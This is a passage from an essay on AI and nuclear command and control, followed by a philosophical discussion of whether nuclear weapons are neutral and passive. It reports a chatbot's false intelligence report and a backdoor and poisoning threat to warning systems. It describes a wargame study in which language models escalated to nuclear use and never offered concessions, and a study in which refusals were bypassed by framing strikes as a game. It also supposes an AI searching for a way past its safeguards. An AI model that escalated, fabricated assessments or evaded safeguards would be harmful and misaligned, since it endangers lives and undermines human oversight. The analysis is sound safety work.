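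Serious nuclear alarms are rarer than targeting decisions, which leaves more time for each. But their rarity also makes it harder to learn how often an automated system is wrong. An officer who approves targets may eventually find out, while a warning officer might serve a whole career without seeing the system make a serious mistake.

AI could also undermine the rule that two different kinds of sensor should report an attack. Suppose infrared satellites and radars each give a false alarm once in a thousand readings, independently of each other. Both would give a false alarm at the same time once in a million readings. If the same AI system interprets both, and misreads both as showing an attack once in ten thousand readings, a false report with two apparent confirmations becomes about a hundred times more likely, and the president would still hear that the satellites and radars agreed.

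An enemy might cause such a failure on purpose. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, describes how an attacker could corrupt the data a system learns from, feed it false sensor readings, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in tests but fails when a particular trigger appears. A nuclear power would have an obvious motive to blind a rival's warning system. It would have much less reason to fake an attack, which might provoke a real one, but a clumsy attempt to blind the system could also cause a false alarm.

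Even if AI speeds up assessment, the president may not get more time to decide. If assessment takes one minute instead of five, planners may build the shorter time into their procedures, or an enemy may deploy faster weapons that use up the four minutes saved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if events move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up.

AI could make nuclear warning and decisions safer in some uses and more dangerous in others. Software that sorts routine signals would probably reduce mistakes if officers can check its results against the original data. Software that assesses an enemy's intentions for a leader is riskier, because no instrument can measure intentions and nobody could check the assessment in time during a crisis.

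### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false American intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18, citing four anonymous sources.

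The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts the incident based on CNN's reporting. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence connected to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear weapons components. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard report, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report. Armed teams were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation. According to The Jerusalem Post, an analyst at a special operations command had discovered that AI produced the report.

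One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, because although boarding a Chinese merchant ship would have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, China would still have had to decide to fight over it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

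The failure was in ordinary intelligence work, not nuclear command. No warning system reported an attack, no nuclear forces are known to have prepared for one, and the president's launch authority was not involved. There were bad analysts before there were chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former air force intelligence officer, told Keating that such analysts never question where their data came from. But with AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment".

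The episode is still relevant to nuclear control because it could have created a crisis between two nuclear states, and false warnings are most dangerous in a crisis. A human was also in the loop at every stage. The analyst chose to send the report and the commanders chose to act on it, but its official format hid that nobody had checked the central claim.

It is harder to say whether a safeguard worked. Someone did check the report before the boarding, as a second layer of review is meant to ensure. But CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the armed services had no common rules for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. If no rule required the check, the operation stopped because one analyst was curious, and another analyst might not have checked. The commanders also had time because a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, whereas a missile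 warning would have left them minutes.

On the first day of the war, an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in Palantir's Maven targeting system was the likely cause, though questions remain about the system's role. Palantir later changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. Software is not always the main cause of such errors, and an old paper map could have led to the same mistake. But Maven helped American forces strike so many targets in one day that people had little time to check each one.

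### Threats that nobody could call off

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a reason why a government might not want to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons, though most writers assume that governments will. A nuclear threat against another nuclear state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. If a computer would carry out the threat automatically, the enemy can no longer count on a leader to reconsider.

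In a survey experiment, members of the British parliament and the British public considered a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attacks on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

Perimeter was meant for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a similar machine could be used for aggression, to protect a conquest with the threat of automatic attack. The machine's owner would deliberately give up negative control, because the machine's bargaining value comes from the owner's inability to stop it.

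A survey cannot show that a real government would give in. The respondents knew from the scenario that the threat was automated, but a real government would have to rely on Russia's claim that it was. Russia could secretly keep an off switch, and NATO might guess that it had. A leader who built such a system would also have to accept the risk that a false alarm would set it off. These are strong reasons not to build one, but they may matter less to a leader who expects to lose a war.

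### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers to see how AI handles a nuclear crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

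On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options only as verbal descriptions, without numbers. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

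At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
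| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs careful reading because GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Twice it chose a lower level, and the accident rule raised that choice to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents reduced their level of violence only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack.

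GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it used them in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. Under a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another, and that models should be tested both with and without deadlines. This matters for nuclear advice because a leader would most likely ask for it with a deadline approaching.

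The high rate of nuclear use is weaker evidence of what an AI adviser would do in reality. The game rewarded winning, and some scenarios described a chance that might not come again. The models also played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them fond of risk. The study had no human players for comparison, although Payne cites earlier research in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. With only 21 games, one or two different outcomes would noticeably change the percentages. The deadlines also came with different stories, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. All three companies have since released newer models.

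A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is a weak safeguard. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, an August 2026 study, tested nine models to see whether the language of a prompt affects their choices about nuclear strikes. Several refused when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game over an invented resource called "oranium".

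Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic worry is that a model will draft the options a leader chooses from. If the model never lists a concession, a tired leader may not think of one and may consider only ways to escalate, even though a human still makes the decision.

### Reviews, and who they would limit

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out a new generation of fail-safe reviews that account for AI. It argues that earlier reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the technology.

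A useful review would have to look beyond the launch system. It could check whether two supposedly independent warnings pass through the same software, and whether officers can still see the original sensor data. It could also run unannounced drills in which the AI confidently gives wrong advice, and count how often people catch the error. Reviews would also have to be frequent, because commercial AI models can change several times a year. The United States ordered its last two reviews about thirty years apart.

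Reviews can find problems, but governments decide which ones to fix. Torges, writing for the research group Forethought, gives a reason to expect them to fix some sooner than others. He is mainly concerned with future conventional forces in which machines replace soldiers. He looks to nuclear command for ways to make those forces safe and finds three kinds of safeguard.

- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders. The codes in an American launch message serve this purpose.
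- **Containment** limits how much of the force one hacked or faulty part can control.
- **Soundness of command** checks whether the order itself should be carried out, for example by requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinates refuse an illegal order.

Integrity and containment protect commanders' control against thieves, hackers and faulty machines, so commanders have good reason to pay for them. Soundness limits commanders, who usually have to agree to the limit and often resist it.

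American nuclear history mostly fits this pattern. The United States now has coded locks on its weapons, but the president still has sole authority to order their use. One exception is that the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted the locks for years. The locks protected the president's control by reducing the control of the officers below, who were also commanders.

Promises to keep a human in the loop also mostly protect the leader's control. They mean that no machine will take the decision away from a president, so a president gives up little by accepting them. They do nothing to stop a president from giving a reckless order or believing a false report.

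Torges treats subordinates who might question, delay or refuse an order as a safeguard, and automation removes them. If software replaces the senior officers best placed to question a nuclear order, or gives them the same mistaken summary the president has read, a bad order will meet less resistance. A rule could require delaying a launch whenever the evidence for an attack had come through a single AI system. But a president would have to accept that rule in advance, and one who feared losing the land-based missiles to a first strike would have a strong reason to refuse.

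## Are nuclear weapons a neutral and passive tool?

People often say that technology is only a tool, and that what matters is who uses it. Applied to nuclear weapons, this combines two claims. The first is that the weapons are neutral, meaning they have no values or politics of their own, only those of their users. The second is that they are passive, meaning they do nothing unless someone uses them. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence. A prison wall is passive, but it isn't neutral, because its purpose is to confine people. A boulder above a road has no politics, yet it can fall on a car without anyone pushing it.

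### The case for neutrality

Philosophers call the claim that technology is value-neutral the neutrality thesis. Most philosophers of technology now reject it, according to Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, but it remains common among engineers and the general public. Its supporters point out that people can use the same technology for very different ends. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who says that satellite navigation began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

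The philosopher Joseph Pitt published the fullest defence of the neutrality thesis in 2014. As Miller and Heyndels reconstruct his argument, a technology could contain values only if people could find them by examining it, and they cannot. Pitt imagines looking at a road bridge and seeing only bricks and stones. "But where are the values," he asks, "do they have colors?" A warhead's blueprint would likewise list masses, shapes and voltages, but not deterrence or aggression. For Pitt, a value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and only people endorse things.

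Pitt adds that one object can mean different things to different people, so it is unclear whose values it would contain. A missile submarine means protection to the country that owns it and a threat to its rivals. He also worries that talk of values in technology gives people an excuse for how they use it. "You can't blame the machine", he writes, because a person chooses to use it.

Nuclear history gives this view some support. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and moved their weapons into storage, which greatly reduced the danger of an accident even though the weapons themselves stayed the same.

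Heyndels replies that Pitt treats a technology as a mere physical object. A hammer can work well or badly, but a rock of the same weight cannot, because nobody made the rock to do anything. If a thing's function is part of what it is, people can look for its values by asking what each part is for. Miller offers a test of this kind, in which an object embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, the function requires certain physical features, and nothing else would justify including those features.

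Parts of a modern American warhead seem to embody moral values. Its strong links, which block the firing circuits until they receive a complex signal, exist to protect people from an accidental explosion. A permissive action link adds cost and one more thing that can break, and its purpose is to keep the decision to use the weapon away from whoever is holding it. Heyndels notes that the neutrality thesis, as philosophers usually debate it, holds that no technology can embody moral values. One clear counterexample is therefore enough to refute it.

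Someone who thinks weapons are neutral could make the weaker claim that a weapon's good and bad values cancel out, so that deterring an attack balances the power to destroy a city. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add up these values, and there is no obvious reason why the total should be zero.

Pitt falls back on a better argument. He accepts that engineers make value judgements, such as how much evidence of safety is enough, but says that every human decision involves them, so finding them in technology is trivial. Miller answers that hardware can outlast the judgement that produced it. Among his examples, the United States was still using 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks to control its nuclear arsenal in 2016. Warhead safety is a more serious case. The Pentagon adopted strict limits on accidental detonation in 1968, but in 1990 about half of the stockpile still lacked the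 design that engineers had developed to meet them. Weapons built on an older judgement about acceptable risk therefore continued to endanger people for more than twenty years after the Pentagon had officially abandoned that judgement.

### Winner's claim about the bomb

The argument so far shows only that designers can build values into a weapon. The political theorist Langdon Winner made a stronger claim, that some technologies bring a particular kind of politics with them whatever their designers want. His main example was the atom bomb.

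*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) begins with technologies whose design settles a political question but could have settled it differently. Winner says a planner built low bridges on Long Island to keep buses, and so poor and black passengers, away from a public beach. Historians have since disputed that story. Coded locks on nuclear weapons are a better-documented example. The same lock can give control to a distant headquarters or to the officer on guard, depending on who has the code.

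Winner thinks that other technologies leave no such room, but he separates two versions of this idea. A technology may require a political arrangement, as a car requires wheels, or it may be strongly compatible with one. Supporters of solar power, for example, say that it suits a decentralised democracy but does not need one. In either case, the arrangement may be internal, covering the people who run the technology, or external, covering the society around them. Claims about the bomb differ greatly when sorted in this way.

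| | Among the people who run the weapons | In the wider society |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb requires it | A rigid chain of command | An end to popular consent to war |
| The bomb is compatible with it | One leader who decides alone | A powerful executive and heavy secrecy |

Winner argues that the bomb's lethal properties demand "a centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command", closed to anything that might make its workings unpredictable. He says the bomb's internal social system "must be authoritarian; there is no other way", under every kind of government. He means that this is a practical necessity, not a logical one. He adds that democracies have to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of public life.

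### Does the bomb require a hierarchy?

Nuclear weapons have existed for long periods without the tight control Winner describes. Around 1960, a single American sentry might be the only barrier between an allied pilot and a usable bomb. American presidents gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and British submarine crews can still fire without a code from ashore. The weapons remained usable throughout, so they do not need central control to function.

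But governments mostly came to see loose control as a fault and tightened it. Salma Shaheen's comparison of nuclear states, cited by Wellerstein, found that several began with ambiguous military control, took years to write formal procedures, and moved towards centralised civilian control. Britain's armed forces held more power in its early system than they do now. According to Wellerstein, practically every nuclear state now appears to give one head of state or government the authority to order nuclear use. These states include democracies, a communist one-party state and a hereditary dictatorship, so the pattern fits Winner's claim that the type of government makes no difference.

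The pattern could have other causes. There are only nine cases, later nuclear states could study the earlier ones, and heads of government usually direct the armed forces anyway. But they do not usually reserve decisions to fire artillery for themselves. In July 1948, when officials pressed President Truman to give the military custody of atomic bombs, he told them that the bomb was not a military weapon. Knight-Boyle quotes him saying that the government had to treat it "differently from rifles and cannon and ordinary things like that", because it killed "women and children and unarmed people". This is fairly direct evidence that the bomb's destructive power, and not just the ordinary habits of government, led to central control.

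It is much harder to argue that the bomb's properties require a single decision-maker. A hierarchy needs someone in charge, but that could be two people or a committee. Israel reportedly requires two ministers to agree, Russia seems to require two of three officials, and the Soviet Politburo, a committee of party leaders, could apparently authorise the military collectively. In reply to Winner, Wellerstein accepts that technology constrains policy, but thinks people often exaggerate how much it dictates the way they must handle it. He compares this to Plato's mistake of reasoning from a ship's need for one captain to a state's need for one ruler.

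The history of American sole authority supports Wellerstein's argument. Truman took control in 1945, years before any missile could cross an ocean. Short missile flight times therefore cannot explain why one person got the power, though they may help explain why presidents have kept it.

In a later version of the essay, Winner (1986) concedes that nothing is "required" of people "in an absolute sense", but suggests that technology influences politics more subtly. Once a dangerous system is running, people justify changes to social life by pointing to what the system needs, and that argument tends to defeat appeals to liberty or equality. The debate about launch authority often goes this way. Reformers say that no one person should be able to start a nuclear war, and opponents answer that there may be no time to ask anyone else. This answer is weak when the president wants to strike first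 and has no deadline, but it has still helped to protect sole authority in general.

Winner also gives an example that counts against his own claim about the bomb. A ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, he writes, but a ship tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker. Warheads locked in a bunker, as most of India's and Pakistan's are thought to be, are more like the ship at the dock. They need guards, careful records and strict rules about access, but not thousands of people ready to obey one order within minutes. The demand for instant obedience comes from keeping weapons ready to fire at short notice, which is a policy a government can change.

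Closing the chain of command to all unpredictable influences might not be safe. Charles Perrow thought that complex, fast-moving systems need both central authority and people near the equipment who use their own judgement. Stanislav Petrov's doubts about a satellite warning were an unpredictable influence, and so is an officer's duty to refuse an illegal order. The bomb seems to require strict control over who can use it, but the record does not support the view that there is only one way to organise that control.

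### Scarry and consent

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio weapons" because they let one person or a small group kill millions. According to a Publishers Weekly review of her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, she considers such weapons monarchical by nature. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and she reads its Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading weapons across the whole population. Nuclear weapons, she argues, give the president control over both the decision to go to war and the weapons themselves.

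Scarry does not think that better safeguards would solve this. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she says the belief that anyone can legitimately possess nuclear weapons under government oversight is more dangerous than accidents or theft. She calls the weapons "utterly incompatible with governance" because the social contract exists to prevent people from injuring one another. Rachel Ablow, who interviewed Scarry in 2018, summarises part of her argument as the claim that the population cannot consent to the use of nuclear weapons because of the way a government would use them.

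The argument rests on a real difference between nuclear and conventional war. A long conventional war needs soldiers, taxes and factories, so a government depends on the cooperation of many people, who can withdraw it during the war. A president could start and finish a nuclear war before most citizens knew about it, with the cooperation of a few hundred people.

By electing governments that keep nuclear weapons, voters may consent in advance to having an arsenal, but not to a particular attack. Secrecy weakens even that advance consent. American voters in the 1960s, for example, could not have approved of predelegation because they did not know about it.

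Wellerstein is less sure than Scarry about the Constitution, which was written in the eighteenth century and does not make clear where nuclear weapons belong. He also cites an analysis that found Congress has often been willing to let presidents wage war, and that some of its members are more aggressive than the president. Popular control and restraint are therefore different goals, since a more democratic procedure could still approve a nuclear attack. *Absolute power*, a review in Business Standard, calls Scarry's argument about consent "legally interesting but highly abstract".

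Events do not support her broadest claim, quoted in Harvard Magazine, that nuclear weapons "undo governments". The United States, Britain, France and India have held contested elections for decades while keeping nuclear arsenals. A narrower claim is much more convincing: in all four countries, voters and legislators have almost no say over a nuclear launch once a crisis begins.

Winner describes how the effects might still spread, citing a legal study by Russell Ayres about plutonium as a fuel for civilian reactors. If someone stole plutonium, Ayres wrote, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming. Workers might face secret surveillance, and courts might lose some of their power to limit the government. The same reasoning would apply even more strongly to a stolen warhead. This kind of danger would come from good control, since a government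 determined never to lose a weapon has a reason to watch everyone near one.

### Institutions that shaped the weapons

Winner and Scarry ask what the weapon does to politics, while the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the political origins of missile accuracy. His *Inventing Accuracy* traces the guidance systems of American and Soviet ballistic missiles through several generations. He argues that missiles became more accurate because particular organisations wanted accuracy, paid for it and disagreed about how to measure it, not as a natural or inevitable result of technical progress.

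MacKenzie, quoted in Beauman (2020), compares nuclear politics to office politics, which looks "intricate, devious, and boring" to an outsider. He thinks this ordinariness is hard to keep in mind because people prefer grander explanations, such as technology or great-power rivalry.

Missile accuracy matters for the control of nuclear weapons because it adds to the time pressure on leaders. An inaccurate missile can destroy a city but is unlikely to destroy a missile in a hardened silo. Once missiles could hit silos, governments with silos had a reason to launch on warning. If MacKenzie is right that accuracy was a choice, some of the pressure on a president during a false alarm comes from decisions made in offices and laboratories decades earlier.

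MacKenzie's evidence fits the neutrality thesis badly, although Pitt could take it as support because it suggests that people are in charge. If organisations built their priorities into missiles, the missiles are not neutral, and a government that inherits them also inherits some of those priorities. The evidence counts mainly against technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. But an essay on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie's concession that "the material world cannot simply be shaped at will". For example, no institution could have made a missile from Russia take three hours to arrive, or made a hydrogen bomb harmless to a city.

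### Are they passive?

Nuclear weapons are not passive in the plain sense of the word. A hammer in a drawer does nothing, but a nuclear weapon contains high explosive, radioactive metal and a mechanism for setting them off, so a fire or a fall can start the arming sequence or detonate the explosive without anyone choosing it. The bomb that fell on Goldsboro in 1961 went through most of its arming sequence while the bomber's crew were trying to save their lives. In the accidents at Palomares and Thule, the high explosive in several bombs went off.

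Engineers fitted nuclear weapons with strong links and weak links because they knew that a weapon could react to a crash when no one was operating it. No accident has ever produced a nuclear explosion, which is an important fact about safety, but it does not show that the weapons are passive.

Warning systems are a different case because they have prompted people to act. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused screens to show missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. Whether "nuclear weapons" were passive that night depends on what the phrase covers. Heyndels notes that "technology" can mean a single object or a whole system of hardware and the people who work with it. The warheads on the bombers were passive, but the system around them was not, and the system is what governments say they control.

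Nuclear weapons affect what people do even while they stay in their silos. A government that practises deterrence uses its weapons every day, because the threat is supposed to influence its rivals whether or not anyone fires. The rivals respond by dispersing submarines, hardening bunkers and shortening their own launch procedures.

The clearest example is the deadline facing a president, who has ten minutes to decide whether to launch because that is what remains of a missile's flight by then. Nobody chose ten minutes as a good length of time to think about nuclear war. Pitt wrote that machines "don't make you do anything", which is fair over several decades, since governments chose to put missiles in silos and to keep the option of launching on warning. It is much less fair to a president during an alarm, who can refuse to launch but cannot get more time to decide.

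### Truman and momentum

People also say that a weapons programme can gather momentum that leaders cannot easily stop. Their main example is the decision to bomb Hiroshima, although Truman insisted in his memoirs that the decision had been his.

The documents that Knight-Boyle collects suggest that nuclear weapons are not a neutral and passive tool. On April 25, 1945, less than two weeks after becoming president, Truman read a memo on the bomb by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves began by saying that the weapon should be decisive in winning the war, and later wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." A specially trained air unit was about to leave for its base overseas, and Groves did not use the memo to ask Truman for any decision.

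In late July, Groves drafted the order to attack, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. Under the order, the air force was to drop the first bomb when the weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more on the listed cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The second attack therefore needed no further decision, and its date depended on when the bomb was ready and the weather was clear. Most historians assume that Truman saw this order, but Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics in 2026 that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman had seen it.

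Wellerstein goes further in *What You May Not Know About Truman*. He thinks Truman probably believed Hiroshima was a military base. Truman had backed Stimson's effort to take Kyoto off the target list, and apparently understood this as a choice between a city and a base. On this account, it was on August 8, two days after the bombing, that Truman learned Hiroshima was a city. The attack on Nagasaki was already under way, and he had not known that a second bomb would be ready so soon. In Wellerstein's view, Truman's first well-informed major decision about the bomb was his August 10 order to stop the atomic bombings.

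Truman's private beliefs are a matter of interpretation, and Wellerstein presents his account of them as the most likely one. The historian Bruce Hunt, writing for Not Even Past, says the most anyone can say with certainty is the narrower point that Truman did not stop a process that already had "enormous momentum" when he took office.

That momentum came from people and not from the bomb. They included planners who had already chosen targets, crews who had trained for a year, and officials who had spent a fortune and wanted a result. Knight-Boyle adds that Truman could have prevented the bombings and chose not to, and that Truman called the news of Hiroshima "the greatest thing in history". One sentence from him on August 10 was enough to stop the attacks. The president could stop the process at any time, but it would go ahead unless he acted, and he did not understand it well enough to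 know what he was allowing. His case shows that a leader can have formal control of a weapon while other people decide how to use it, but it is poor evidence that technology has a will of its own.

### A bomb and a machine that decides

People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the bomb as a technology that humans control. In his book *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that knives and bombs cannot decide whom to kill, whereas AI can process information and make decisions itself. He therefore regards AI as an agent, not a tool. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies similarly distinguishes guns, which only make some kinds of killing more likely, from autonomous weapons, which can kill people by themselves.

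The contrast holds for the bomb itself. The bomb at Goldsboro reacted to rising air pressure and the passage of time, but only in the few ways its designers had wired into it. The bomb could not look for another route when a switch blocked the firing signal. An AI system can choose among actions in situations its developers never considered.

This difference affects which safeguards will work. A strong link is safe because an accident is extremely unlikely to produce the right pattern of pulses. That reasoning fails against something that can search for the pattern. Nuclear engineers have also dealt with intelligent opponents, such as thieves and rogue crews, by using codes kept elsewhere, guards and two-person rules. But those opponents were always separate from the weapon, whereas a capable AI system might itself look for a way past its safeguards.

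Harari's contrast is less helpful if it suggests that bombs stay under control because they cannot make decisions. People decide whether to launch, and a false alarm can lead them to do so. The distinction between a tool and a decision-maker also applies within the nuclear system itself. If some former Soviet officials are right about Perimeter, it could have sent a launch order without a human decision, using sensors and fixed rules from the 1980s. The system would not have needed to be intelligent, but a government would have had to be willing to connect its parts.

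### Escaping control without having aims

Nuclear accidents and false alarms are evidence that people can lose control of something that has no goals, as they can with a boulder or a forest fire. The causes were stored energy, connections that nobody had noticed, and people acting quickly on bad information, none of which requires the weapon to have a goal. People sometimes argue from these cases that technology in general is out of control or has purposes of its own, but the evidence doesn't support that broader conclusion.

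Nuclear weapons do not represent all technology. Winner himself called the bomb "a special case", and few other machines can kill a million people because of one mistake. If one weapon embodies values, then not every technology is neutral, but some still could be. The nuclear record is most relevant to systems with similar features, such as great destructive power, hidden interactions and too little time to correct an error. A large chemical plant has most of these features.

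The same caution applies to AI. The failures of nuclear control do not show that AI systems will have harmful aims of their own, which is a question about how developers train them and how they behave. A good nuclear record would not be reassuring about AI systems either, because warheads do not try to get past their locks. But the nuclear record does offer one lesson for AI, which is that a system can be dangerous before anyone has settled whether it has aims, as when the faulty chip of 1980, which had none, sent bomber crews running to their aircraft.

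Pitt's worry about excuses is still fair. If weapons are neither neutral nor passive, a leader who launches on a false alarm might blame the machine. Miller replies that the neutrality thesis also provides excuses, because it lets the people who make weapons leave all the moral questions to the people who use them. He cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who admitted to exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. A president who ordered a mistaken launch would share responsibility with the officials who kept the missiles ready to fire within minutes, and with the engineers who knew the warning system was unreliable and said nothing.
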